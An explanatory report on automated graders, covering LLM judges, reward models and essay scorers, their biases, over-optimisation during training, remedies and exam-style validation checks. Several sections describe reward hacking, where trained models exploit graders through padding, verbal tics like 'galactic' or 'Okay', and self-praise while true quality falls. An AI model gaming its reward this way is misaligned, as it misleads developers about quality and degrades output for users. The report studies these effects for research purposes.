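When a task has a correct answer, researchers can test whether a judge lacks knowledge by giving it that answer. In LongJudgeBench, a reference answer raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy at checking final answers from 60% to 89%, and Kimi-K2.6's from 58% to 85%. The questions come from a set on which strong models had disagreed, so the low starting accuracy is partly by design. But the judges could clearly compare answers when given a reference.

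Researchers can't check a grader's literary taste against an answer key, but they can train it on the new task and see whether it improves. On LitBench, the trained reward model scored 20 points higher than the untrained Llama judge. Disagreement among readers can't explain this gap, because both were tested on the same labels. Xia and colleagues found a similar gain on their four-way choices, where Qwen3-8B rose from 54% to 75% after training on story preferences. Graders can therefore learn much of literary taste, at least that of a particular group of readers.

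The experts who scored the plain-text research reports agreed with one another 68% of the time. With a scoring guide, the four judges in the table above agreed with the experts' average score on 71% or 72% of comparisons. As with essay scorers, agreeing with an average is easier than agreeing with one person, but these figures suggest that disagreement among people accounts for a good part of the judges' remaining errors.

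Ying and colleagues give no such figure for WritingPreferenceBench, which makes its results hard to interpret. Suppose that for each pair, any reader has a 70% chance of preferring the more popular text, and that the label follows the majority of three readers. A judge that always picked the more popular text would then match the label only 78% of the time, and a fourth reader would match it just 61% of the time. If readers of creative writing disagree this much, the LLM judges' average of 54% is poor but not far below a single reader's 61%.

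One result suggests that the English labels are more consistent than that. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.8%, which a model can't do unless the labels follow some pattern it can detect. If that score is right, disagreement among readers can't explain why most other graders scored below 60%. But no other grader in the test came within 13 points of it in English, and another research group should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on it. Having a few dozen new readers judge a sample of the pairs would also help, and would cost far less than building another benchmark.

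## What happens when a language model is trained against a grader with these weaknesses?

The accuracy figures for reward models and LLM judges come from fixed sets of texts, whose writers weren't trying to please the grader being tested. During training, however, the language model's answers change in response to the grader's rewards.

A student uses an essay scorer a few times and gets back little more than a number, while a training algorithm can try many thousands of answers. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short stories in 200 steps. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 instructions and a reward model scored them, for a total of 102,400 scored answers in a fairly short experiment. After scoring, the algorithm made answers that scored above the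 average for their instruction more likely and the others less likely.

This procedure reinforces whatever raises the reward, whether or not it improves the writing. If padding raises the score, the model pads more of its answers.

### Length and polish

Longer essays tend to get higher scores in timed tests, and reward models can learn a similar pattern from people's choices between answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, fitted reward models to three sets of comparisons and used each one to train a language model:

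| Comparisons | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation of reward and length | Average tokens, before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 56% | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions) | 60% | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 63% | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 27% |

The last column shows how much the reward rose within groups of answers of similar length. On WebGPT it hardly rose. The people who labelled those comparisons only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores followed length closely, and training more than doubled the length of the answers. The rise in reward for technical answers depended less on length, partly because those answers were already near the maximum length.

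Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, up to a target. On the three tasks, an automatic judge preferred the resulting answers over those of the original model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. Training with the real reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%.

The judge may have favoured long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD were even longer, yet they won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length apparently also made the answers more descriptive.

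LLM judges had the same weakness. On AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% against the model's ordinary answers, and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%. They then fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model answered, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero, to estimate the verdict at equal length, changed the two win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%.

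More recent graders still differ from people, though not always in the same direction. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, changing one feature at a time, and had three people judge each pair. Four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For versions with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models didn't favour jargon overall, but they penalised it much less than people did. Each human figure comes from about 90 pairs and could be off by ten points, but both gaps are more than 26 points.

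Some of these preferences match what people want. The reward models chose the version with more structure, such as a list, 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The reward models also favored flattery no more than people did. However, three LLM judges chose the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

The result for jargon resembles Page's experience with uncommon words. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54% of the time. Jargon can be a useful proxy for expertise in ordinary answers because the two often occur together. The rewritten answers had the jargon without any extra expertise, and people mostly rejected them.

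Developers have tried to remove the bias towards length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions. Each question had a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones penalised them, and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a padded correct one. All five also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were stated with uncertainty.

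A maths answer can be short and still complete, so this experiment doesn't show how length affects the scores the newer models give to stories or reports. But developers can no longer assume that a reward model favours long answers, and need to check whether it favours long or short ones for each model and task.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. With 16 answers and normally distributed rewards, the highest reward is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

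The winner's quality is usually less exceptional, because part of its reward comes from things other than quality. If reward and quality jointly follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is:

gain in quality = correlation between reward and quality × 1.77

Both gains are in standard deviations. With 1,000 answers, the multiplier rises from 1.77 to about 3.24:

| Correlation of reward and quality | Picks the better of two answers | Gain, best of 16 | Gain, best of 1,000 |
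|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 75% | 1.24 | 2.27 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| −0.2 | 44% | −0.35 | −0.65 |

The last row could describe a grader that rewards length on a task where readers want brevity, such as a memo. Choosing an answer at random would then be better than using the grader, and giving the grader more answers to choose from would make the result worse.

A developer who looked only at the rewards couldn't tell these three cases apart, because the winner's reward rises by 1.77 standard deviations in all of them.

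Readers can use the second column to convert benchmark accuracy into a rough gain. An accuracy of 53%, about the average for scalar reward models on WritingPreferenceBench, corresponds to a correlation of 0.09 and a gain of only 0.17 from the best of 16. Even that gain may be too high, because the benchmark's pairs had clear gaps in quality.

### Why quality can rise and then fall

In the table, more answers always help when the correlation is positive. In practice, quality often improves at first and then gets worse, even with a reward model that works well on ordinary answers. This happens because strong optimisation selects unusual answers, and the correlation only describes typical ones.

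*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a language model that can give only three answers. Two have probabilities of 49% each and qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% a score for something irrelevant.

Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the other two. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. It is so rare that reward and quality still have a correlation of 0.82 over the model's ordinary output. Best-of-n sampling gives these results:

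| Answers generated | Chance that the worst answer wins | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 256 | 99% | 0.40 |

With four answers to choose from, the reward model usually picks the best answer over the mediocre one. With 256, the worst answer almost always appears, and the reward model picks it whenever it does. The reward model would still score highly on a test of a few hundred ordinary answers, because only a handful of them would show the flaw.

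### The formulas for over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human raters would have had to make a huge number of judgements, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and used most of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

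Their formulas use the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n sampling it has a simple form:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score is:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and its training data. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how much the proxy's errors reduce quality as the answers become more unusual.

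With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling from 16 answers gives a KL of 1.84 and a d of 1.35, so the gain is 1.35 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.35), or about 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.00 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. In general, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With the formula for reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

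Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it still fitted. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

They attribute the two constants mainly to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy makes quality rise more slowly than the reward, but on its own it wouldn't make quality fall. They think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where it helps.

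Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping the training early and didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

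The experiment's main limitation is its gold model. If the gold model shares a bias with the proxies, such as a preference for length, the experiment counts that bias as quality. The gold score also can't reveal cases where human labellers choose answers that only look good.

### What later studies found

Later work supports the general shape of the curves. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall in best-of-n sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which strong optimisation of an imperfect reward must eventually lower quality.

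The exact formula is less certain. Some methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation.

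Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gain from each proxy grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this formula, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons brings half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000.

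Their theory also gives a ceiling on the gain:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the spread of quality among answers, K is the limit on the KL divergence, and M is the number of comparisons. The chance that an answer in the data is also a candidate answer to a new instruction is p, a rough measure of how well the data apply to new instructions. With 100,000 comparisons and a loose KL limit, the ceiling is about 3.9σ if p is 1 in 100, but only 1.5σ if p is 1 in 100,000. This calculation is highly simplified because it treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others. Still, it suggests that developers should optimise less strongly on unfamiliar tasks, even when the reward model has a lot of training data.

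These experiments used models instead of human readers too, so they can't show where human judgements of quality would start to fall.

### Is the damage worse on some kinds of task?

Few studies compare the effect of this training across kinds of writing. The best recent evidence on open-ended tasks comes from Baldo and colleagues, who trained one model to write stories and another to reply as a mental health counsellor. They estimated quality with outside benchmarks. The story-writing model, trained with LitBench's reward model, peaked at a benchmark score of 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end of training. The counselling model's score fell from 3.69 to 3.37. The reward kept rising in both cases while the benchmark scores fell.

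By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the instruction, and about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay". Either word is harmless in a single answer, so a reward model that scores one answer at a time can miss the repetition. In counselling, the score for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54, but the score for communication problems typical of AI fell from 3.29 to 2.52.

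*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that, in creative writing, a language model trained with a scalar reward model added long passages explaining or praising its own work. Compared with the output of a model trained with the paper's own method, which uses a generative reward model, these passages were about seven times as long and the full answers were 45% longer.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to a comparison by task. On maths problems, the trained models' answers averaged 433 to 557 tokens, close to the original model's 466. On open-ended instructions, a model trained with a reward model on maths averaged 400 tokens and one trained on chat averaged 729, compared with 668 for the original model. The chat training therefore lengthened answers by only 9%, and the figures don't show whether readers found the longer answers worse.

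Singhal and colleagues found larger differences between tasks, but each task had its own reward model and data. To isolate the effect of genre, researchers would have to use one reward model to train separate copies of a language model on stories, letters and memos, and have people rate the results at several points during training.

### Training compared with exam coaching

Gao and colleagues connect their results to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of the earlier sources they cite for the idea is the psychologist Donald Campbell, who also warned that once test scores become the goal of teaching, they become a worse measure of what pupils know and can distort what schools teach.

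If an exam rewards well-supported arguments, some of the teaching to the test will make students better at arguing. Similarly, reward and quality rise together in the early part of Gao's curves. The trouble starts when there is an easier way to raise the score than improving quality.

Coaches also find weaknesses by trial and error, and candidates switched to new essay templates once Pearson's detector recognised the old ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report a similar shift during training. When they penalised length, the language model's answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred without the length penalty. The experiment used one small model, but it shows why a shorter average answer isn't enough evidence that a correction has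 worked.

Like Pearson, Baldo and colleagues made repeated updates. Every five steps, a second language model reviewed 32 recent answers and could add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. The final benchmark score for stories was 60.5, compared with 54.8 without the penalties. Some habits persisted at a low rate, and replies beginning with "Okay" kept getting more common until a penalty explicitly covered them.

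Training a model against a grader differs from coaching an exam candidate in several ways. A candidate has to memorise a template and reproduce it under time pressure, and can still write normally after the exam, whereas training changes how the model writes for everyone who uses it. No candidate would produce an essay like BABEL's in an exam room, but a model can drift towards strange text during training if each small step raises the reward. Nobody could read all 102,400 stories from a training run, while on the GRE a human rater reads every essay in addition to the automated grader. The model can drift this way without any intention to deceive, although people can also attack LLM judges with text designed to get a favourable verdict regardless of quality.

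Developers can stop training when quality peaks, an option exam boards lack. To find the peak, they need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model. They may already have human ratings or a trusted benchmark for a familiar task, but for a new genre they may have only the reward. In both of Baldo's experiments, the reward was still rising as the answers got worse.

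## What makes a grader carry over better to new tasks?

Developers have five main ways to make a grader more reliable on unfamiliar writing. They can train it on more varied tasks, give it explicit criteria, have it reason before it scores, show it a few graded examples of the new task, or average the scores of several graders. Most tests of these methods change the topic or the rubric but not the genre.

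### More varied training tasks

A scorer trained on a single prompt can rely on words specific to that topic, which help little on other prompts. If the training essays answer many prompts, each topic word helps with only a few prompts, so the scorer gains more from signs of quality that apply across prompts, such as logical transitions.

Bexte and colleagues tested this with a scorer that computes embeddings of a new essay and a reference essay with a known score, then predicts the difference between their scores. If the reference has a 4 and the predicted difference is −1, the new essay gets a 3. The final score is the average over 25 references.

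Some versions trained on pairs of essays answering the same prompt, and others on pairs answering different prompts, where topic words are less useful. Adding prompts didn't change the number of training pairs, so more data can't explain any gain.

Scorers trained on essays from a single prompt had an average QWK of 0.77 on that prompt and 0.44 on the others in ASAP, and 0.75 and 0.60 in PERSUADE, a larger collection of American school essays. As Bexte and colleagues added more prompts, scorers trained on same-prompt pairs tended to get worse, while those trained on different-prompt pairs held steady or improved. The largest reported gain on new prompts, from 0.26 to 0.55, seems to be the difference between these two kinds of pairs, not between few prompts and many. Adding prompts therefore wasn't enough without pairing essays across them. Even 0.55 is far below what a single-prompt scorer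 achieves on its own prompt.

PERSUADE also allows a rough test of a change in the kind of task. Some of its prompts ask students to use a source text, and others are independent of any source. These are the average QWKs on new prompts for scorers trained on one prompt:

| Training prompt | New source-based prompts | New independent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Source-based | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Independent | 0.53 | 0.69 |

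Training on the other kind of prompt lowers a grader's performance by 0.05 on source-based essays and by 0.13 on independent ones. All these essays are argumentative, so performance could drop more when a grader trained on essays is used on stories.

Training on more prompts can also make a grader worse. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Automated Essay Scoring With Three Techniques*, compared scorers trained on one ASAP prompt with scorers trained on all eight, and so on eight times as many essays. The scorers trained on all eight did better with 16 or 32 graded essays per prompt. They did worse above 64, and with 128 their QWK was about 0.04 lower.

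One way to help a grader carry over to a new prompt is to rely more on some training prompts than others. Lee, Liang and Wu (2025), in *Composable Cross-prompt Essay Scoring by Merging Models*, trained a separate model on each prompt and combined the models' parameters, using ungraded essays from the new prompt to decide how much each model should contribute. The combined model worked better than one trained on all the prompts together, even when the new essays came from another collection.

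There is less evidence on reward models. The EnGRICH reward model, trained on LitBench's pairs and other data, did better on the WQ-Arena writing comparisons than the one trained on LitBench's pairs alone. That fits the idea that varied training data helps, but the two models also differ in other ways.

### Explicit criteria

A grader trained only on overall scores has to infer which qualities of the writing earned them. Explicit criteria make those qualities clearer, and developers can change the criteria when the task changes.

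*When Rubrics Change* tested whether a scorer can apply a rubric it has never seen. It used 500 argumentative essays by American students, which people had scored with six rubrics, each covering one aspect of critical thinking, such as the use of counterarguments or the strength of evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four of the rubrics and tested it on the other two with new essays, rotating the rubrics so that each was tested once.

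In some versions, the model also rated six general traits of each essay before giving the score. These included how clearly the essay states its claim, whether it explains how the evidence supports the claim, and whether it considers other views. GPT-4.1 supplied the trait ratings used in training, and nobody checked them by hand.

The main measure was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common scores equally. Predicting the traits raised it from 0.353 to 0.403. A full description of what earns each score mattered more, since macro F1 was 0.220 when the model had only the rubric's name and a short definition.

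The researchers also trained the model on the test essays themselves, with human scores on the four training rubrics but not on the two test rubrics. This raised macro F1 to 0.431, and traits then added almost nothing. When they used the model's own predictions instead of the human scores, macro F1 reached only 0.376. GPT-5 scored 0.450 without training on these essays, so using a stronger model may help more than any of these techniques.

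Criteria can also supply the reward for language models. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an LLM judge checks each criterion separately and a program combines the results into one number. Suppose a user wants a memo recommending a supplier. The criteria might be that it names the supplier in the first paragraph (3 points), gives the cost (2), mentions a risk (2) and stays under 300 words (1). A memo that meets every criterion except the word limit gets 7/8, or 0.875. A general reward model might give a memo a higher score for being longer, but here the extra length lowers the reward.

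*Autorubric* (2026) used this method to train a language model on instructions with about seven expert-written criteria each. On 81 instructions held out from training, the average share of criteria met rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the answers became a third shorter. This is encouraging because training made answers longer in many other cases. The gain is probably slightly overstated, though, because the researchers used the same 81 instructions to choose which version of the model to keep.

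In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), training in maths and coding worked better when the judge had a rubric of typical errors. But these tasks have checkable answers, so the result may not apply to letters or stories.

The criteria also have to be good. A survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, cites an experiment in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a benchmark for judges from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another experiment, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics tended to focus on format and length and miss requirements the user hadn't stated. Kucia and colleagues' results on essays also show that a full rubric can make a judge less accurate.

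The survey also describes a proof that any fixed list of criteria must fail on some task, because there is always a possible standard of quality that is uncorrelated with the list's scores. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in real tasks, but a rubric for persuasive letters could miss everything that makes a story good. Somebody has to write new criteria for a new genre, and the judge has to apply them correctly. Measuring separate traits was already difficult for the scorers tested on ICLE++.

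### Reasoning before the verdict

Many graders write an explanation before giving a score. In principle, this makes them look for evidence in the text and apply the criteria to it, instead of relying on a general impression.

In *When Rubrics Change*, training the model to write a short justification before scoring raised macro F1 from 0.279 to 0.353. The gain may not come from the reasoning itself, because the smaller model was also learning from a stronger model's explanations. GPT-4.1 wrote the training justifications after being given the correct score for each essay. The smaller model also still needed the rubric's full description. Without it, a second measure of agreement with the human scores stayed close to zero whether or not the model justified its scores.

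When the model had to write an observation about each of the six traits instead of only rating it, macro F1 fell from 0.403 to 0.329, which is worse than using no traits.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that asking nine language models to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of their majority vote from 72.0% to 69.2% and made them more likely to be wrong about the same items. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. This task is much simpler than grading an essay.

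Choi and colleagues tested an essay scorer that uses explanations written by a language model. With about 1,000 graded essays per prompt, its published average QWK was 0.708, slightly above the 0.701 of their own basic scorer. With 32 graded essays, the explanation-based scorer got 0.421 and the basic one got 0.593. They attribute the explanation-based scorer's poor result to predicting one trait after another, which lets an early error affect later scores, so the explanations may not be at fault.

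The evidence from reward models is also mixed. On WritingPreferenceBench, the three models that generate reasoning before choosing did better on average than the scalar ones, but one of the three performed at chance in Chinese.

### A few graded examples from the new task

Grading some texts from the new task is the most direct remedy, since it shows the grader what people value there. Choi and colleagues measured how many essays this takes on ASAP. The last column adds all their techniques, including picking the best of several training runs and averaging four models:

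| Graded training essays per prompt | Basic scorer | With all techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| About 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

In the first three rows, each scorer also needed an equal number of graded essays for tuning, so "32" means 64 in total. That is still far fewer than the roughly 1,000 training essays in the last row.

The most useful single technique was a simple correction for scorers' tendency to avoid the highest and lowest scores. The researchers used the tuning essays to measure the error at each end of the scale, then stretched the predictions to offset it. With 32 training essays, this raised QWK from 0.60 to 0.64.

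Ungraded essays helped less than graded ones. The scorer graded the remaining essays on the prompt, kept 256 of its most certain predictions across the range of scores, and trained on them as if they were human scores. This raised QWK by 0.016, whereas going from 16 to 32 graded essays had raised it by 0.105. Ungraded essays helped more in two collections by English learners, raising QWK by 0.06 on TOEFL essays and 0.04 on ELLIPSE. Li and Ng's transductive scorers also learn from ungraded essays, but a scorer can't learn from such essays that readers of a new genre want something different.

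Choi and colleagues report that, without the extra runs and averaging, training on 32 essays gave 91% of the QWK that the basic scorer reached with about 1,000. The figure was lower on the TOEFL essays (81%) and the ELLIPSE essays (83%), where one model had to cover all the prompts.

These results also help explain why scorers did so badly on the stories of ASAP prompt 7 when it was held out. The table sets the best results on held-out prompts from Do and colleagues beside those of Choi and colleagues, who trained on the prompt itself. Both average QWK over the overall score and separate traits:

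| ASAP prompts | No graded essays from the prompt | 32 graded essays | About 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (stories) | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 8 (stories) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| The other six | 0.59–0.67 | 0.63–0.69 | 0.70–0.76 |

With 32 graded essays, prompt 7 had the best result of all eight prompts, so its stories aren't hard to score once a scorer has seen a few of them. Prompt 8 remains difficult even with plenty of training essays, though it has fewer than the other prompts. The scorers in the first column are different systems, so the comparison is rough, but the gain of 0.23 on prompt 7 is far larger than the gains on the persuasive and source-based prompts. Graded examples therefore seem to help most when the new task is least like the old ones.

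A large language model can use graded examples without any training if the developer puts them in its instructions. Choi and colleagues cite results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same three collections. On ASAP, its QWK rose from 0.26 with no examples to 0.53 with five and 0.60 with twenty. On TOEFL essays, it scored 0.58 with five examples but 0.50 with twenty. Developers therefore can't assume that more examples are better, and need extra graded essays to check.

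Reward models probably need more labels than essay scorers, because a comparison shows only which of two answers is better. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, and LitBench's reward model was trained on almost 44,000 pairs of stories. LitBench might have needed fewer pairs, especially if it started with a model that could already interpret stories fairly well.

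### Averaging several graders

Averaging several graders' scores reduces errors that differ from one grader to the next. Suppose nine graders each overrate padded essays by 0.5 points and also make random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the random errors are independent, averaging cuts their standard deviation to 0.6/√9 = 0.2. But the average still overrates padded essays by 0.5 points.

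A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent graders a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A group of n graders whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent graders. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset.

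When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The panel was about as accurate as its best member on one of the three sentence datasets and less accurate on the other two. But a developer would need some labelled examples to know which judge is best.

More capable judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from a general benchmark. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the panel was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 93% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five weaker open-weight models raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8 but lowered the vote's accuracy to 91.5%, so more independent errors don't guarantee a better verdict if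 the added judges are much weaker. On a set of safety comparisons, however, the larger panel was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for the three strong judges alone.

Averaging several models improves essay scoring slightly. When Choi and colleagues averaged four models trained on different samples of the graded essays, QWK rose by about 0.01, both with 32 training essays and with about 1,000.

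In *Helping or Herding?*, the classic study for reward models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) built groups of five reward models that differed only in the random choices made during training. When a single reward model picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat the original language model's summary 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models raised this to 87.3% if they differed only in their final training on human preferences, and to 90% if their general training was also separate.

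The average of the five reward models still rewarded habits that all five scored highly. After a chatbot was trained against it, about half of the chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues think this happens because the language model moves towards answers unlike any in the preference data, and all the reward models make the same error on those answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same problem on school maths questions. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but it still kept rising after the answers had started to get worse.

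Averaging graders' scores therefore does little to protect against a change of genre. If every grader learned from timed essays that longer is better, all of them will probably overrate a long memo, and their agreement will look like strong evidence that the memo is good.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how good the evidence is that they make a grader more accurate on new tasks:

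| Remedy | Evidence | Tested on a change of genre? |
|---|---|---|
| A few graded examples | Strong for essay scorers, with large gains in three collections | Indirectly, on the ASAP stories |
| More varied training tasks | Good for essay scorers, weak for reward models | Partly, between source-based and independent essays |
| Explicit criteria | Moderate, and dependent on who writes them | No, mainly on new rubrics and instructions |
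| Averaging several graders | Good for random errors, but strong evidence that it fails for shared ones | No |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Mixed | Only on WritingPreferenceBench, where the models also differed in other ways |

The order of the middle three remedies is debatable. Explicit criteria might rank higher if researchers tested them properly on a new genre, because only they let a developer state directly that a memo should be short. A good test would have one grader score letters, stories and memos, first with a general rubric and then with one written for each genre.

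The case for graded examples is harder to dispute. They are also the only remedy that lets a developer check whether any of the other four has worked, because the developer can set some examples aside for testing.

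## Which checks used by exam programmes would work for reward models?

Examples graded by people show how accurate a learned grader is on those examples. An exam programme also has to decide how accurate the grader must be, and to notice if it starts scoring badly later.

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), a widely used guide, lists five kinds of evidence: whether the scorer suits the purpose of the test, whether it agrees with human raters, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether those scores generalise across tasks and versions of the test, and how they affect test takers, including particular groups.

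The numerical limits that programmes use mostly concern agreement. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, give the usual ones:

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement between machine and human (QWK or correlation) | At least 0.70 |
| Shortfall compared with the agreement between two humans | Less than 0.10 |
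| Difference between machine and human averages (SMD) | Less than 0.15 |

The threshold is 0.70 because its square is 0.49, which means the machine accounts for roughly half the variance in human scores. This is a convention, and a poor grader can meet it. The invented word counter from the start of this report had a QWK of 0.76 and the same average score as the human rater. It would pass all three checks unless two humans agreed with a QWK of 0.86 or more. It is still ruled out, because counting words doesn't suit the purpose of the test.

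The result can also depend on which essays a programme uses. Casabianca and colleagues study PRMSE, which measures how well a machine predicts the average score an essay would get from many raters. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a machine that gives every essay the overall average score. They mention a test question on which a scorer had a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of 0.25. By their own formulas, these figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same essays, so they may come from different samples. PRMSE requires essays that at least two people have rated, and programmes often have few of those. In the study's main data, only 568 of 11,532 test takers had two human scores.

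### Approving and watching a scorer in Texas

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes these checks in use on the state's reading tests. The tests had 16 short questions and 8 essay questions, each with its own scoring models. The contractor, Cambium, first fitted the models to answers from earlier trials. After the exam, it refitted them to a human-graded sample of the new answers and rescored all the answers. This took about 6,300 human-graded answers per essay question, including those set aside for testing.

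People graded 28% of the answers, and their scores replaced the machine's. The system sent them a random tenth of the answers as a check. It also sent answers with many unfamiliar words, essays with odd combinations of scores, and answers the machine was likely to have scored wrongly. Cambium had trained a separate model to find these likely errors by predicting whether the machine's score would match a human's.

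On the random sample, every question met the limits, with QWKs between 0.81 and 0.92 for the two parts of the essay score. On the essays that the system had sent to people because of low confidence, QWK was between 0.38 and 0.76. The lower range is a good result for the system because it means the essays sent to people were ones the machine scored badly. Human raters also agreed less on these essays.

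The agency applied the same limits separately to boys, girls, three ethnic groups, poorer students and students still learning English. The only failures were on short questions, one for boys and one for English learners. For comparison, e-rater's difference of 0.68 for GRE test takers in mainland China is more than four times the limit of 0.15.

However, these checks didn't cover the roughly 10% of essays that got a 0 from fixed rules, mostly because they had eight words or fewer or because at least 80% of their text matched the passage or question. The system didn't send these essays to people, and the agreement figures leave them out. Most probably deserved a 0, but the published results don't show how many didn't.

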